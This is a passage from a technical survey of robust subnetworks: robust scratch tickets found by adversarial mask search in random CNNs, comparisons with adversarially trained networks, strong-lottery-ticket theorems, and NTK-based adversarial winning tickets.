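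Chen and colleagues' results do not fit this explanation easily. Robust Bird takes its mask from a few epochs of natural training, before any robust solution exists for the subnetwork to relearn. Ideal Gas Quotas uses random weights and a mask chosen without training, and it came within 0.1 points of the dense network in natural accuracy and 1.4 points in robust accuracy. Flying Bird discards the initial value of every weight that it removes and later restores. Good accuracy under adversarial training at 90% sparsity therefore does not require a special match between mask and initial weights. The match matters far more when the weights are never trained, as in *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, which reports robust subnetworks inside random networks. Robustness then depends on which initial values the mask keeps.

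## Robust scratch tickets in randomly initialized networks

In *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (NeurIPS 2021), Fu, Yu and colleagues reported that networks with random weights contain subnetworks that resist adversarial examples about as well as adversarially trained networks of similar size. They call these subnetworks robust scratch tickets (RSTs) and find them by adapting edge-popup. The search still changes only the scores that decide which weights to keep, but it computes those changes on perturbed images instead of clean ones.

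### The objective and the search

Let θ be the random weights, s a list with one score per weight, and m(s) the mask that keeps the highest-scoring weights. The search tries to solve

$$\min_{s}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(\theta\odot m(s),\;x_i+\delta_i,\;y_i\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \|m(s)\|_0\le k$$

The inner maximization is the same as in adversarial training. The outer minimization changes only s, so θ keeps its initial values. Fu and colleagues apply the limit k layer by layer, so every layer has the same remaining ratio.

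On CIFAR-10 the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw the weights at random and fix them. Give each weight a score.
2. Take a batch of 256 training images and build the current mask by keeping the highest-scoring weights in each layer.
3. Take seven PGD steps on the pixels to raise the loss of the masked network.
4. Compute the loss on the perturbed images and use the straight-through estimator to get a gradient for every score, including the scores of weights outside the mask. Take one gradient step in the scores.
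5. Go back to step 2 with the next batch. After 160 passes through the data, keep the final mask and discard the scores.

The learning rate for the scores starts at 0.1 and drops to a tenth of its value after 80 epochs and again after 120. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the search makes about 31,000 score updates. Each update follows a new attack on the current subnetwork.

*Robust Binary Models by Pruning Randomly-initialized Networks* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives pseudo-code for the same search and notes that the straight-through estimator does not affect the attack. The mask stays constant while PGD changes the pixels, so the gradient with respect to the pixels is exact, and only the score update uses an approximation. The estimator therefore cannot cause gradient masking, although something else in the network could.

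A linear classifier shows how the attack changes which weights are worth keeping. Suppose the classifier computes f(x) = Σ mᵢwᵢxᵢ and predicts the sign of the result, and the correct label y is +1 or −1. The margin y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is right. The worst perturbation moves each input against the sign of its weight, which leaves a margin of

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\;=\;\sum_i m_i\,\big(y\,w_i x_i-\epsilon\,|w_i|\big)$$

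Under attack, each weight in the mask lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ|, however useful it is. For example, if four weights of size 1 add 0.5, 0.3, 0.05 and −0.2 to the average margin on clean inputs, the best mask for clean inputs keeps the first three. An attack with ε = 0.1 reduces the contributions to 0.4, 0.2, −0.05 and −0.3, so the best mask keeps only the first two. Deep networks are not linear, but the example gives a reason to expect robust masks to be sparser than natural ones.

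### Results on CIFAR-10

Fu and colleagues searched for tickets in ResNet-18 and a much wider residual network, WideResNet-32. They tested the tickets under PGD-20 at ε = 8 and averaged the results over three random seeds. For comparison, they adversarially trained the dense versions of both networks. They report the tickets' accuracy mostly as differences, and the values in the table are calculated from these.

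| Network | Weights in use | Natural accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD-20, ε = 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, dense, adversarially trained | 11.2 million | 81.73 | 50.19 |
| ResNet-18 ticket, 20% remaining | 2.2 million | 79.30 | 48.11 |
| WideResNet-32, dense, adversarially trained | about 45 million | 85.93 | 52.27 |
| WideResNet-32 ticket, 10% remaining | about 4.5 million | 83.45 | 51.33 |

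The ResNet-18 ticket has a fifth as many weights as the trained dense ResNet-18, and none of them are trained. Its natural accuracy is 2.43 points lower and its robust accuracy is 2.08 points lower. The WideResNet-32 ticket has 60% fewer weights than the dense ResNet-18, but its natural accuracy is 1.72 points higher and its robust accuracy is 1.14 points higher.

That second comparison supports the paper's main claim, which concerns networks of comparable size, but it counts only the weights that remain in the ticket. The search selected those weights from a random network about four times as large as the dense ResNet-18, and this larger pool partly explains the good result. At a fixed number of stored weights, the WideResNet-32 ticket is the better network, but adversarially training all the weights of its parent gives natural accuracy 2.5 points higher and robust accuracy 0.9 points higher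 than the ticket's.

The dense baseline is fair. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained the same ResNet-18 variant against PGD-7 and reached 82.46% natural accuracy and 50.69% robust accuracy at ε = 8, the latter measured under a stronger attack with 50 steps and ten restarts. Chen and colleagues' dense ResNet-18, at its best checkpoint, was also within about a point of Fu and colleagues' on both measures.

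The tickets in the table are among the better ones. Fu and colleagues also tested a system that, for each prediction, picks at random from six tickets with remaining ratios between 5% and 30%. Its expected accuracy on clean images is the average of the six tickets' accuracies, which was 77.49% for ResNet-18 and 81.87% for WideResNet-32, about four points below the dense networks. On CIFAR-100 the averages were 52.12% and 54.72%, against 56.88% and 61.14% for the dense networks. The typical loss of natural accuracy is thus larger than the 2.43 points in the ResNet-18 example, and larger still on the harder CIFAR-100.

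### ImageNet and the size of the parent network

For ImageNet, Fu and colleagues replaced PGD-7 in the search with a single FGSM step from a random starting point and ran it for 100 epochs. The table gives their results at two perturbation strengths. The parent sizes are calculated from the ticket sizes and remaining ratios.

| Network | ε | Weights in parent | Weights in use | Natural accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
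|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, dense, adversarially trained | 2 | – | 11.17 million | 56.25 | 37.09 |
| ResNet-50 ticket, 40% remaining | 2 | 23.5 million | 9.41 million | 53.84 | 35.24 |
| ResNet-101 ticket, 25% remaining | 2 | 42.5 million | 10.62 million | 60.56 | 40.65 |
| ResNet-18, dense, adversarially trained | 4 | – | 11.17 million | 50.41 | 25.46 |
| ResNet-50 ticket, 40% remaining | 4 | 23.5 million | 9.41 million | 46.36 | 21.99 |
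| ResNet-101 ticket, 25% remaining | 4 | 42.5 million | 10.62 million | 54.84 | 26.68 |

At ε = 2, the ResNet-101 ticket beats the trained dense ResNet-18 by more than four points in natural accuracy and 3.56 points in robust accuracy. At ε = 4, its robust advantage shrinks to 1.22 points. The ResNet-50 ticket is worse than the dense ResNet-18 on both measures at both values of ε. All three networks use roughly the same number of weights, so the result depends on how large and deep the parent is. The ResNet-101 ticket keeps its parent's depth, which makes the dense ResNet-18 a rather weak baseline. The table includes no trained sparse ResNet-101 with the same number of weights, which would separate the effect of depth from the effect of the search.

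For comparison, Wong and colleagues trained all the weights of a ResNet-50 with the same kind of single-step attack and reached 60.90% natural and 43.43% robust accuracy at ε = 2, and 55.45% and 30.18% at ε = 4. The ResNet-50 ticket is seven to nine points lower on all four measures, even though Wong and colleagues tested their network with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts. Part of the gap comes from sparsity, since the ticket uses 40% of the weights.

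The gap also appears without adversarial examples. In experiments by Ramanujan and colleagues, a random ResNet-50 with 30% of its weights remaining reached 68.6% accuracy on ImageNet, 7.5 points below the trained dense network's 76.1%. Selecting random weights instead of training them lowers natural accuracy by a similar amount with or without adversarial examples, which suggests that ordinary ImageNet networks are too small for selection to replace training in either case.

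### What the search depends on

On CIFAR-10, tickets that kept about 5% to 40% of the weights came close to the dense network's accuracy. Accuracy fell outside this range, as it does in natural searches, but only gradually above 40%. Under AutoAttack, a ResNet-18 ticket that kept 70% of the weights had robust accuracy only about four points below the dense network's.

This range is lower than the 30% to 70% that worked best in natural searches, as expected from the linear example. Liu and colleagues observed the same shift in their networks, which reached their best robust accuracy under equal layer shares at 80% sparsity. They relate it to an earlier finding that adversarial training tends to produce sparse convolutional filters.

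The equal share per layer has a mathematical justification, which Liu and colleagues worked out. If layer i has nᵢ weights and keeps kᵢ of them, the number of possible masks is the product of the binomial coefficients C(nᵢ, kᵢ). Moving one kept weight from layer a to layer b multiplies this number by

$$\frac{k_a}{n_a-k_a+1}\cdot\frac{n_b-k_b}{k_b+1}$$

When layer a keeps a clearly larger share than layer b, this factor is greater than 1, so the move increases the number of possible masks. That number is therefore largest when all layers keep nearly the same share.

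Having many possible masks helps little if one layer keeps too few weights. The first layer of a typical residual network has three input channels and 64 filters of size 3 × 3, or 1,728 weights, and at 99% sparsity only 17 of them remain. Adding or removing one weight then greatly affects all later layers, which makes the search unstable. When Liu and colleagues ran Fu and colleagues' published code at this sparsity, the ResNet-18 ticket had a robust accuracy of 31.98% under AutoAttack, against 41.50% for a dense network. Letting small layers keep a larger share of their weights raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 36.88% to 39.62% in a separate test on ResNet-34, also at 99% sparsity and with the same kind of random weights that Fu and colleagues use. Some of the failure of very sparse tickets therefore comes from how the search divides the weights between layers.

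The distribution of the random weights matters too. Fu and colleagues compared four initializations and found tickets with all of them, but one of them, the signed Kaiming constant, was consistently the best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in both natural and robust accuracy. It sets every weight in a layer to +σ or −σ at random, with

$$\sigma=\sqrt{2/n_{\text{in}}}$$

where n_in is the number of inputs to each neuron. The other three draw weights from normal or uniform distributions, which contain many values near zero. Such weights contribute little even if the search keeps them. With a constant magnitude, every weight is equally strong and the search only has to decide whether its sign is useful. After masking, a layer contains just three values, −σ, 0 and +σ. Natural searches on ImageNet had shown the same preference.

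Fu and colleagues also tested whether the search could remove weights in groups, which would make the network easier to speed up on ordinary hardware. The groups were rows of a convolutional kernel, whole kernels and whole channels. The search still found tickets when removing rows or kernels, but with a larger drop in robust accuracy. It found no tickets with decent robustness when removing channels.

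Their explanation is that a whole block of random weights is unlikely to be useful by chance. For example, the nine random signs in a 3 × 3 kernel have a 1 in 512 chance of all matching a desired pattern. A search over individual weights can drop those with the wrong sign, but a kernel-wise search must keep or drop all nine. Grouping also reduces the number of choices. A layer of these kernels with 64 input and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights to select from, but only 4,096 kernels, or 64 channels on either side. Ye and colleagues got accurate robust networks by removing whole filters, but they trained the remaining weights, and training can correct a block's wrong initial values.

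### Weak attacks during the search

On CIFAR-10, Fu and colleagues repeated the search with one-step attacks in place of PGD-7. Plain FGSM and FGSM with a random start both produced robust tickets, although PGD-7 gave higher robust accuracy at every remaining ratio. They conclude that better attacks during the search could produce more robust tickets than those they report. This applies particularly to ImageNet, where they used only one-step attacks.

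The success of plain FGSM is surprising, because it often fails when used to train weights adversarially. When Wong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with FGSM starting from the unperturbed image, the network reached 85.18% natural accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy under PGD. Robust accuracy can collapse suddenly during such training, which they call catastrophic overfitting. They suspect the cause is the narrow range of FGSM's examples, which Mądry and colleagues had also blamed. When the attack starts from a clean image, it changes almost every pixel by the full ε. Starting from a random point was enough to prevent the collapse and gave 85.32% natural and 44.01% robust accuracy.

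Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) found the same in *Towards Practical Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Adversarial Training*. Their FGSM-trained network had 89% robust accuracy against FGSM but 0.4% against PGD-20.

One possible explanation for the difference is that a mask search has less freedom to overfit, since it can switch weights on and off but cannot fine-tune their values to defeat one particular attack. Fu and colleagues did not test this, and other explanations are possible. Wong and colleagues found that the learning-rate schedule and the number of epochs also affect whether the collapse happens, and that stopping early preserved some robustness, with 71.14% natural and 38.86% robust accuracy. Separating these explanations would require training weights and masks with the same FGSM attack and schedule.

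### Comparison with a trained ticket

Fu and colleagues compare their untrained tickets with one that Li and colleagues trained. On a wide residual network under PGD-20 at ε = 8, the untrained ticket had 51.39% robust accuracy at 90% sparsity, and the trained one had 50.48% at 80% sparsity. Fu and colleagues conclude from this that their tickets are of high quality despite their untrained weights.

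Li and colleagues obtained their ticket with a shortened version of the original lottery ticket procedure. They trained the dense network with FGSM, removed the smallest 80% of its weights in one step, reset the remaining weights to their initial values and trained them against PGD-10 for 70 epochs. They also reported natural accuracy and a dense baseline, but the comparison leaves out both.

| Network | Natural accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD-20, ε = 8 (%) |
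|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, dense | 86.21 | 50.07 |
| Li and colleagues, trained ticket, 20% remaining | 87.85 | 50.48 |
| Fu and colleagues, dense | 85.93 | 52.27 |
| Fu and colleagues, untrained ticket, 10% remaining | 83.45 | 51.39 |

The two results are not directly comparable, because Fu and colleagues' dense network was already 2.2 points more robust than Li and colleagues' dense network, which is more than twice the 0.9-point gap between the two tickets. The two groups evidently trained or tested in ways that shift all the numbers. Compared with its own dense network, the trained ticket gained 1.6 points of natural accuracy and 0.4 points of robust accuracy, while the untrained ticket lost 2.5 and 0.9 points respectively. The trained ticket's natural accuracy is also 4.4 points higher. However, the untrained ticket is twice as sparse, and Li and colleagues report the best accuracy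 their network reached at any time during training, which slightly inflates their results.

The training lengths and attacks also differ, and the architectures may too. Fu and colleagues report using WideResNet-32 and Li and colleagues WideResNet-34-10, though the sizes are close. The figures show that an untrained ticket can have robust accuracy in the same range as a trained one, but not that it is better.

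### What "no training" means

*Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* concludes in its abstract that adversarial training of the weights is "not indispensable towards adversarial robustness". The experiments support the literal claim, since no weights change and the resulting networks have substantial robust accuracy under PGD-20. According to Liu and colleagues, the tickets have no learned batch-normalization parameters either.

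The search is a form of adversarial training that optimizes a mask instead of the weights. It uses the same labelled images and attacks, and it minimizes the same loss by gradient descent. The results therefore do not show that adversarial examples are unnecessary, because every ticket in the paper comes from a search that used them. Fu and colleagues do not report the robust accuracy of a mask found on clean images, which would be the natural control.

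A mask can also store a lot of information about the training data. Keeping 20% of N weights allows about 2^(0.72N) different masks, so specifying one takes about 0.72 bits per weight. For ResNet-18, which has 11.2 million weights, that is about 8 million bits, or one megabyte. Recording the correct class of every CIFAR-10 training image would take only about 166,000 bits. A mask takes far fewer bits than a set of trained weights, which normally uses 32 bits per weight, but choosing one is still much more than a light adjustment to an already robust network.

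The phrase "inborn robustness" in the title of Fu and colleagues' paper can mislead. They found tickets for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, in a ResNet-18 with the same random initialization, so only the masks differ between the two tasks. The information the network uses to classify house numbers, including under attack, must therefore be in the mask. The search can find many different classifiers in the same random weights.

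Fu and colleagues similarly attribute the tickets' robustness to the locations of the weights that the search selects. They cite Qiu and Suda's earlier argument that the locations of weights hold most of what training encodes, and they describe learning a network's structure as a complement to learning its weights. The results fit that description better than the idea that initialization provides robustness without any learning. They are still interesting under this weaker interpretation, because it was far from obvious that choosing which random weights to keep would be flexible enough to satisfy an adversarial objective, which is harder than satisfying a natural one.

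### What the search costs

Fu and colleagues begin their paper with the heavy computation of adversarial training, which can take 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. Their mask search has the same problem, because with PGD-7 each update takes eight gradient computations, whether it changes weights or scores. One epoch of search takes about as much computation as one epoch of adversarial training on the same network, and the total depends on the number of epochs.

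The next table compares the search with the weight training of Wong and colleagues on the same architectures. The third column is the number of epochs times the number of gradient computations per update. The CIFAR-10 epoch counts for Wong and colleagues are estimates based on their running times.

| Method | Epochs | Gradient computations per training image | Natural / robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
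| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, mask search with PGD-7, 20% remaining | 160 | 1,280 | 79.30 / 48.11 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, weight training with PGD-7 | about 40 | about 320 | 82.46 / 50.69 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, weight training with one-step FGSM, random start | about 30 | about 60 | 83.81 / 46.06 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, mask search with one-step FGSM, random start, 40% remaining | 100 | 200 | 53.84 / 35.24 |
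| ImageNet, ResNet-50, weight training with one-step FGSM, random start | 15 | 30 | 60.90 / 43.43 |

The CIFAR-10 rows use ε = 8 and the ImageNet rows use ε = 2. The tickets were tested with PGD-20 and the trained networks with the stronger PGD-50 with ten restarts, so the comparison slightly favours the tickets.

On CIFAR-10, the mask search used four times as many gradient computations as weight training with the same attack, and the result was about three points worse on both measures. Wong and colleagues measured 105 seconds per epoch for PGD-7 on one consumer graphics card. At that speed, 160 epochs would take 4.7 hours. Their own training run took 69 minutes, and on ImageNet they needed 12 hours on four such cards.

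Unlike Fu and colleagues, Wong and colleagues were trying to make training fast. Their short runs rely on a learning rate that rises and then falls, half-precision arithmetic and, for ImageNet, smaller images in the early epochs. A mask search could perhaps use the same shortcuts. The table therefore shows that the published search is no faster than training weights, but it does not prove that masks take longer to learn.

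Sparsity does not speed up the search much either, because removing individual weights saves little time on ordinary graphics cards. In Li and colleagues' timings, training for 100 epochs took 137,105 seconds with 80% of the weights removed and 134,764 seconds with the dense network.

Specialized hardware could skip the removed weights, but edge-popup would benefit less than ordinary sparse training. Liu and colleagues calculate that computing score gradients takes no less work as the network gets sparser, because weights outside the mask need them too. Suppose a chip could skip every removed weight in a layer at 90% sparsity. Forward passes and pixel gradients would then take a tenth of the arithmetic they need in a dense layer, but score gradients would still take the full amount. With seven attack steps per update, the search would take about 1.5 times as much arithmetic as adversarial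 training of the same subnetwork with a fixed mask.

Robust scratch tickets take little storage. A random network can be rebuilt from the seed that generated it, so only the seed and the mask need to be stored. The mask needs at most one bit per weight, about 3% of the space that 32-bit weights take up. Several tasks can share one random network, each with its own mask. These savings may justify the long search for someone who has to keep many robust classifiers on a small device. If only one robust network is needed, adversarial training of the weights would give higher accuracy with no more computation.

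## What has been proved about robust subnetworks

Fu and colleagues found robust subnetworks in a few random networks by experiment. Theorems can cover whole classes of networks, but only idealized ones. Some show that a wide enough random network contains strong tickets, and these imply a result about robustness. Another theorem is about subnetworks that adversarial training can make robust.

### Copying a trained network by pruning a random one

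Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proved the first theorem on strong tickets. Their target f is a fully connected network with ℓ layers and ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. Its weights must be moderate: no layer's weight matrix may make a vector longer, and no weight may exceed 1/√n_in, where n_in is the number of inputs to the layer. The random network has 2ℓ layers, and its weights come from the uniform distribution between −1 and 1. If it is wide enough, then with high probability there is a mask whose subnetwork g satisfies

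$$\sup_{\|x\|_2\le 1}\;\|g(x)-f(x)\|\;\le\;\eta$$

where η is any error chosen in advance. The bound holds for the worst input of Euclidean length at most 1, which is much stronger than an average over test images.

The proof copies one weight at a time. Because a ReLU would cut off negative signals, the proof uses the identity a = σ(a) − σ(−a), where σ is the ReLU, and sends the positive and negative parts of each signal along separate paths through an extra hidden layer. These extra layers double the depth the random network needs. For each target weight, the mask keeps one random path for each part, with a strength that is close enough. With d inputs, a random pair of paths fits with probability roughly η/d, so each weight needs more than d/η candidates. For a target of width d, the random network's width is about d⁵ℓ²/η², up to logarithmic factors.

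In *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020), Pensia, Nagle and colleagues reduced this enormously by letting the mask keep several random weights for each target weight and add them up. Suppose the target weight is 0.30 and the ten random candidates are

0.83, −0.47, 0.12, −0.91, 0.56, −0.28, 0.95, −0.64, 0.37 and −0.09.

The closest single candidate is 0.37, which is off by 0.07. But each of the ten candidates can be included or left out, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sums. They lie between −2.39 and 2.83, with an average gap of about 0.005, and one of them is 0.56 + 0.37 + 0.12 − 0.47 − 0.28 = 0.30. Each additional candidate doubles the number of sums, so the number of candidates needed grows with log(1/η), instead of with 1/η as it would with single candidates. This is difficult to prove rigorously because the sums share terms and are not independent. Pensia and colleagues rely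 on a theorem about random subset sums that Lueker proved in 1998.

For a target of width d and depth ℓ, their random network again has 2ℓ layers, and a width of

$$C\,d\,\log\frac{d^2\ell}{\min\{\eta,p\}}$$

is enough, where C is a constant and p is the permitted probability of failure. With d = 100, ℓ = 3 and η = p = 0.01, the logarithm is about 15, so the width is about 1,500 times the constant. The earlier formula gives about 9 × 10¹⁴ before constants and logarithmic factors. The same random network also works for all targets at once. With probability 1 − p, it contains a close copy of every network of that shape whose weight matrices satisfy the norm condition, and only the mask changes from one to the next. Fu and colleagues observed something similar on a small scale when they found tickets for two datasets in the same random ResNet-18.

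Pensia and colleagues also proved that the logarithm is unavoidable. Suppose that, for each linear map from d inputs to d outputs with norm at most 1, a random network can be pruned to approximate the map to within η with probability at least one half. The network must then have at least on the order of d² log(1/η) weights, whatever their distribution. They proved this by counting masks, since a smaller network has too few to come close to every such map.

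### From approximation to robustness

Both theorems bound the error on every input in the ball, so we can infer a consequence for robustness from them, even though neither involves adversarial examples.

Let f_k(x′) be the target's score for class k on a perturbed input x′, and let y be the correct class. The margin is the difference between the correct class's score and the highest rival score. If every score of the subnetwork g is within η of the target's, the correct score can fall by at most η and a rival's can rise by at most η, so

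$$g_y(x')-g_k(x')\;\ge\;f_y(x')-f_k(x')-2\eta .$$

If the target's margin exceeds 2η at every input that the attacker may choose, the subnetwork classifies all of them correctly. For example, suppose the margin never falls below 0.5 anywhere in the perturbation ball. Then any η below 0.25 is small enough. At the worst point the target might give the correct class 1.3 and a rival 0.8. With η = 0.2, the subnetwork's scores could be as close as 1.1 and 1.0, and its prediction would still be right. With η = 0.3, they could be 1.0 and 1.1, and the attack would succeed. (Pensia and colleagues bound the length of the whole error vector, so in their theorem √2η can replace 2η.)

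The perturbed inputs must also lie in the unit ball, the region the theorem covers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so if they run from 0 to 1, its Euclidean length can be up to √3,072, or about 55. Dividing every image by 55 brings it and its perturbed versions into the unit ball. In a ReLU network without bias terms, this also divides the outputs by 55, so the margin of 0.5 shrinks to 0.009 and η has to be below 0.0045. A 55-fold reduction in η adds only about 4 to the logarithm in Pensia and colleagues' formula, but multiplies the width by about 3,000 in the older one. If the target's weight matrices have norms up to B, they must be rescaled too, which divides the margin by Bˡ for a network of l layers and adds l log B to the logarithm. In principle, then, robustness requires little extra width if a robust target of the same shape exists.

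That condition is hard to meet. The theorems transfer robustness from a target network, and robust targets currently come from adversarial training. The margin must also be positive over the entire perturbation ball, which PGD cannot establish because it tests only the points it visits. A proven lower bound on the margin would be enough, and the subnetwork would then resist every attack in the threat model, including adaptive ones.

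The same reasoning applies to vulnerable targets. If an adversarial example makes the target's output for a wrong class exceed its output for the correct class by more than 2η, a close copy also misclassifies that example. A wide enough random network therefore contains copies of naturally trained networks that share their adversarial examples, as well as copies of robust networks.

### What the theorems leave out

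Most importantly, the existence theorems don't provide a way to find the mask. Malach and colleagues point out that a fast algorithm guaranteed to find the best subnetwork of a random three-layer network would also find a nearly optimal two-layer network for any data. Computer scientists believe no fast algorithm can do this in general. This limit concerns the worst case, and edge-popup still works well on photographs, but it means no existence theorem can guarantee that a search will succeed.

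One can build the mask directly when the target's weights are known. Pensia and colleagues did this for a two-layer MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons and a natural accuracy of 97.19%. For each of its 397,000 weights, they drew about 21 random numbers and used an optimization program to find the best subset. Most of the resulting weights were well within 0.01 of their targets, and the copy had the same natural accuracy. They did not test robust accuracy. The computation took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores. At that rate, a network with ResNet-18's 11.2 million weights would take about 25 days and 235 million random numbers. The method saves no training because it starts from a trained network.

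Fu and colleagues found their robust tickets in an ordinary ResNet-18. By these figures, that network is much too small to contain a copy of a trained ResNet-18 using this construction, so the theorems do not cover their experiments. But a ticket only has to classify one kind of image well, not copy a particular network. The theorems require the random network to be able to imitate every target in a large class.

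The initialization differs too. Pensia and colleagues' proof works for any distribution that includes some uniform component, such as the normal distribution. Fu and colleagues got their best tickets with the signed Kaiming constant, which takes only two values per layer and so has no uniform component. Subset sums of the two values ±σ are all integer multiples of σ, so adding more terms does not let them approximate an arbitrary target.

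The theorems also assume fully connected layers without batch normalization, while the experiments use residual networks that normally include it. *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Natale, Ferré and colleagues, 2024) lists later proofs for convolutional networks, random biases and other activation functions, and one that needs only ℓ + 1 layers instead of 2ℓ. These proofs bring the theory closer to practical architectures, but they still guarantee only that a mask exists.

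Fu and colleagues' search found no reasonably robust tickets when it had to remove whole channels. A theorem by Malach and colleagues helps explain this failure, although it covers only two-layer networks and Fu and colleagues' networks had many more layers. Malach and colleagues proved that removing whole neurons from a random two-layer network is about as powerful as keeping all its random neurons and training only the output layer. Such a network cannot efficiently imitate even a single ReLU neuron on normally distributed inputs. Removing individual weights is strictly more powerful. Natale and colleagues also cite a proof that structured tickets exist in much larger random networks, so the obstacle may be size.

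### How sparse the ticket can be

In Pensia and colleagues' construction, the mask keeps a constant fraction of the random network, because most of the subset sums use about half of their candidates. Malach and colleagues' ticket has about as many weights as its target, but the random network around it is gigantic, so the ticket is extremely sparse. Natale and colleagues worked out the cases between these extremes.

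They require every subset to have the same size. Ten weights have 1,024 subsets, but only 252 of these contain exactly five weights and only 45 contain two. Getting at least 1,024 different pairs takes 46 random weights. Keeping a smaller share therefore requires a larger pool. For a target with ℓ layers of width d, Natale and colleagues show that the number of weights in the random network has to be of the order of

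$$d^2\,\frac{\log^2(\ell d^2/\eta)}{H(\gamma)},\qquad H(\gamma)=-\gamma\log_2\gamma-(1-\gamma)\log_2(1-\gamma)$$

where γ is the remaining ratio. The binary entropy H measures how many masks there are with that ratio. It is largest at γ = 0.5 and falls to zero as γ does. They also prove a lower bound that matches this up to a logarithmic factor, so the trade-off is close to the real one. The table shows what it implies if the numerator stays the same.

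| Remaining ratio | H(γ) | Size of random network, relative to 50% | Size of ticket, relative to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2.1 | 0.43 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12.4 | 0.25 |

Keeping 1% of the weights instead of 50% requires a random network twelve times larger, so the ticket is only four times smaller. The margin argument still applies, because these tickets satisfy the same worst-case error bound. A robust target with a wide enough margin therefore has robust strong tickets at any chosen sparsity, if the random network is large enough.

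The entropy formula does not explain why robust searches do best when they keep less than half of the weights, because it counts the available masks regardless of their purpose.

### The neural tangent kernel

In *Finding Dynamics Preserving Adversarial Winning Tickets*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2022) study subnetworks whose weights are trained after the mask is chosen. They look for a mask that makes the sparse network learn in the same way as the dense one. If adversarial training makes the dense network robust, it should then make the sparse network robust too. They use the neural tangent kernel to compare how the two networks learn. This kernel describes how a training step on one input changes the output on another.

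Take a network with a single output f and the squared loss ½(f(u) − y)² on one training input u. A gradient step with learning rate r changes the weights by −r(f(u) − y)∇θf(u). To first order, the output on any other input v then changes by

$$\Delta f(v)=-r\,\Theta(v,u)\,\big(f(u)-y\big),\qquad \Theta(v,u)=\nabla_\theta f(v)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(u)$$

The kernel Θ is large when the outputs on u and v depend on the same weights in the same way, so that a correction for one carries over to the other. If Θ is zero, training on u leaves the output on v unchanged.

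The kernel generally changes as the weights do, but in very wide networks it changes very little. Lee and colleagues proved that the change during natural training is of the order of 1/√n for layers of width n. In such networks, the initial kernel and outputs almost completely determine the course of training, so one can predict from the initialization how a masked network will learn.

Adversarial training changes one part of this. The weights take a gradient step on the attacked images, written X̃ₜ at time t, but what we want to follow is the output on the clean images X. With N training images and labels Y, Shi and colleagues derive

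$$\frac{d f_t(X)}{dt}=-\frac{r}{N}\,\Theta_t(X,\tilde X_t)\,\big(f_t(\tilde X_t)-Y\big)$$

Θₜ(X, X̃ₜ) is called the mixed tangent kernel because it pairs clean images with attacked ones. The attacked images depend on the current network, so they also change during training.

### Choosing a mask that preserves the dynamics

If two networks have the same outputs on their attacked images and the same mixed kernel, their outputs on clean images change in the same way. Shi and colleagues require this only at initialization, where θ₀ denotes the random weights, and choose the mask that minimizes

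$$\frac1N\big\|f_{\theta_0}(\tilde X_0)-f_{m\odot\theta_0}(\tilde X_0^s)\big\|^2+\frac{\gamma^2}{N^2}\big\|\Theta_0(X,\tilde X_0)-\Theta_0^s(X,\tilde X_0^s)\big\|_F^2$$

The superscript s marks the sparse network, which has its own attacked images. The first term compares outputs, and the second compares kernels by summing the squared differences between their entries. γ sets the relative importance of the two terms. Labels affect the terms only through the attack.

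A linear network with two weights shows what the objective rewards. Let f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ with both weights at 0.5, and train it on the input (1, 0), whose target is 1. The gradient of a linear network's output with respect to its weights is the input, so the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs. The attack can change each entry by 0.1, which turns the training input into (0.9, −0.1) for the dense network. The table shows how one training step with learning rate 0.1 changes the output on a second input, (0.6, 0.8), for the dense network and its two one-weight subnetworks.

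| | Dense | Keep weight 1 | Keep weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output on the attacked training input | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Mixed kernel | 0.46 | 0.54 | −0.08 |
| Change in output on the second input | +0.028 | +0.030 | −0.008 |

The mask that keeps weight 1 is close to the dense network on both terms of the objective and learns almost the same thing from the step. The other mask moves the second output in the wrong direction.

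To find the mask, the algorithm trains a copy of the network, called the student, to minimize the objective, and periodically resets the mask to keep the student's largest weights. After 20 epochs it discards the student's weights and trains the masked original weights adversarially for 100 epochs. Shi and colleagues call the result an adversarial winning ticket. Because the student's weights have moved away from θ₀, the ticket that training starts from may not match as well as the student does.

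### What the theorem guarantees

Shi and colleagues' theorem assumes a fully connected network with layers of equal and sufficiently large width, trained with the squared loss. Constants must bound the first and second derivatives of both networks' outputs with respect to the input throughout training, and C combines these constants. If α² is the smallest value of the objective, then at every step up to T

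$$\mathbb E_{x}\,\|f_t(x)-f_t^s(x)\|^2\;\le\;4(\alpha+4C\epsilon)^2$$

where ε is the perturbation strength. They present this as proof that adversarial winning tickets exist.

The proof is conditional because it does not ensure that α is small at a useful sparsity. It also requires the learning rate to shrink in proportion to 1/T, which keeps the total amount of training below a fixed limit regardless of the number of steps. The average is taken over clean training images, whereas the theorems on strong tickets cover the worst input.

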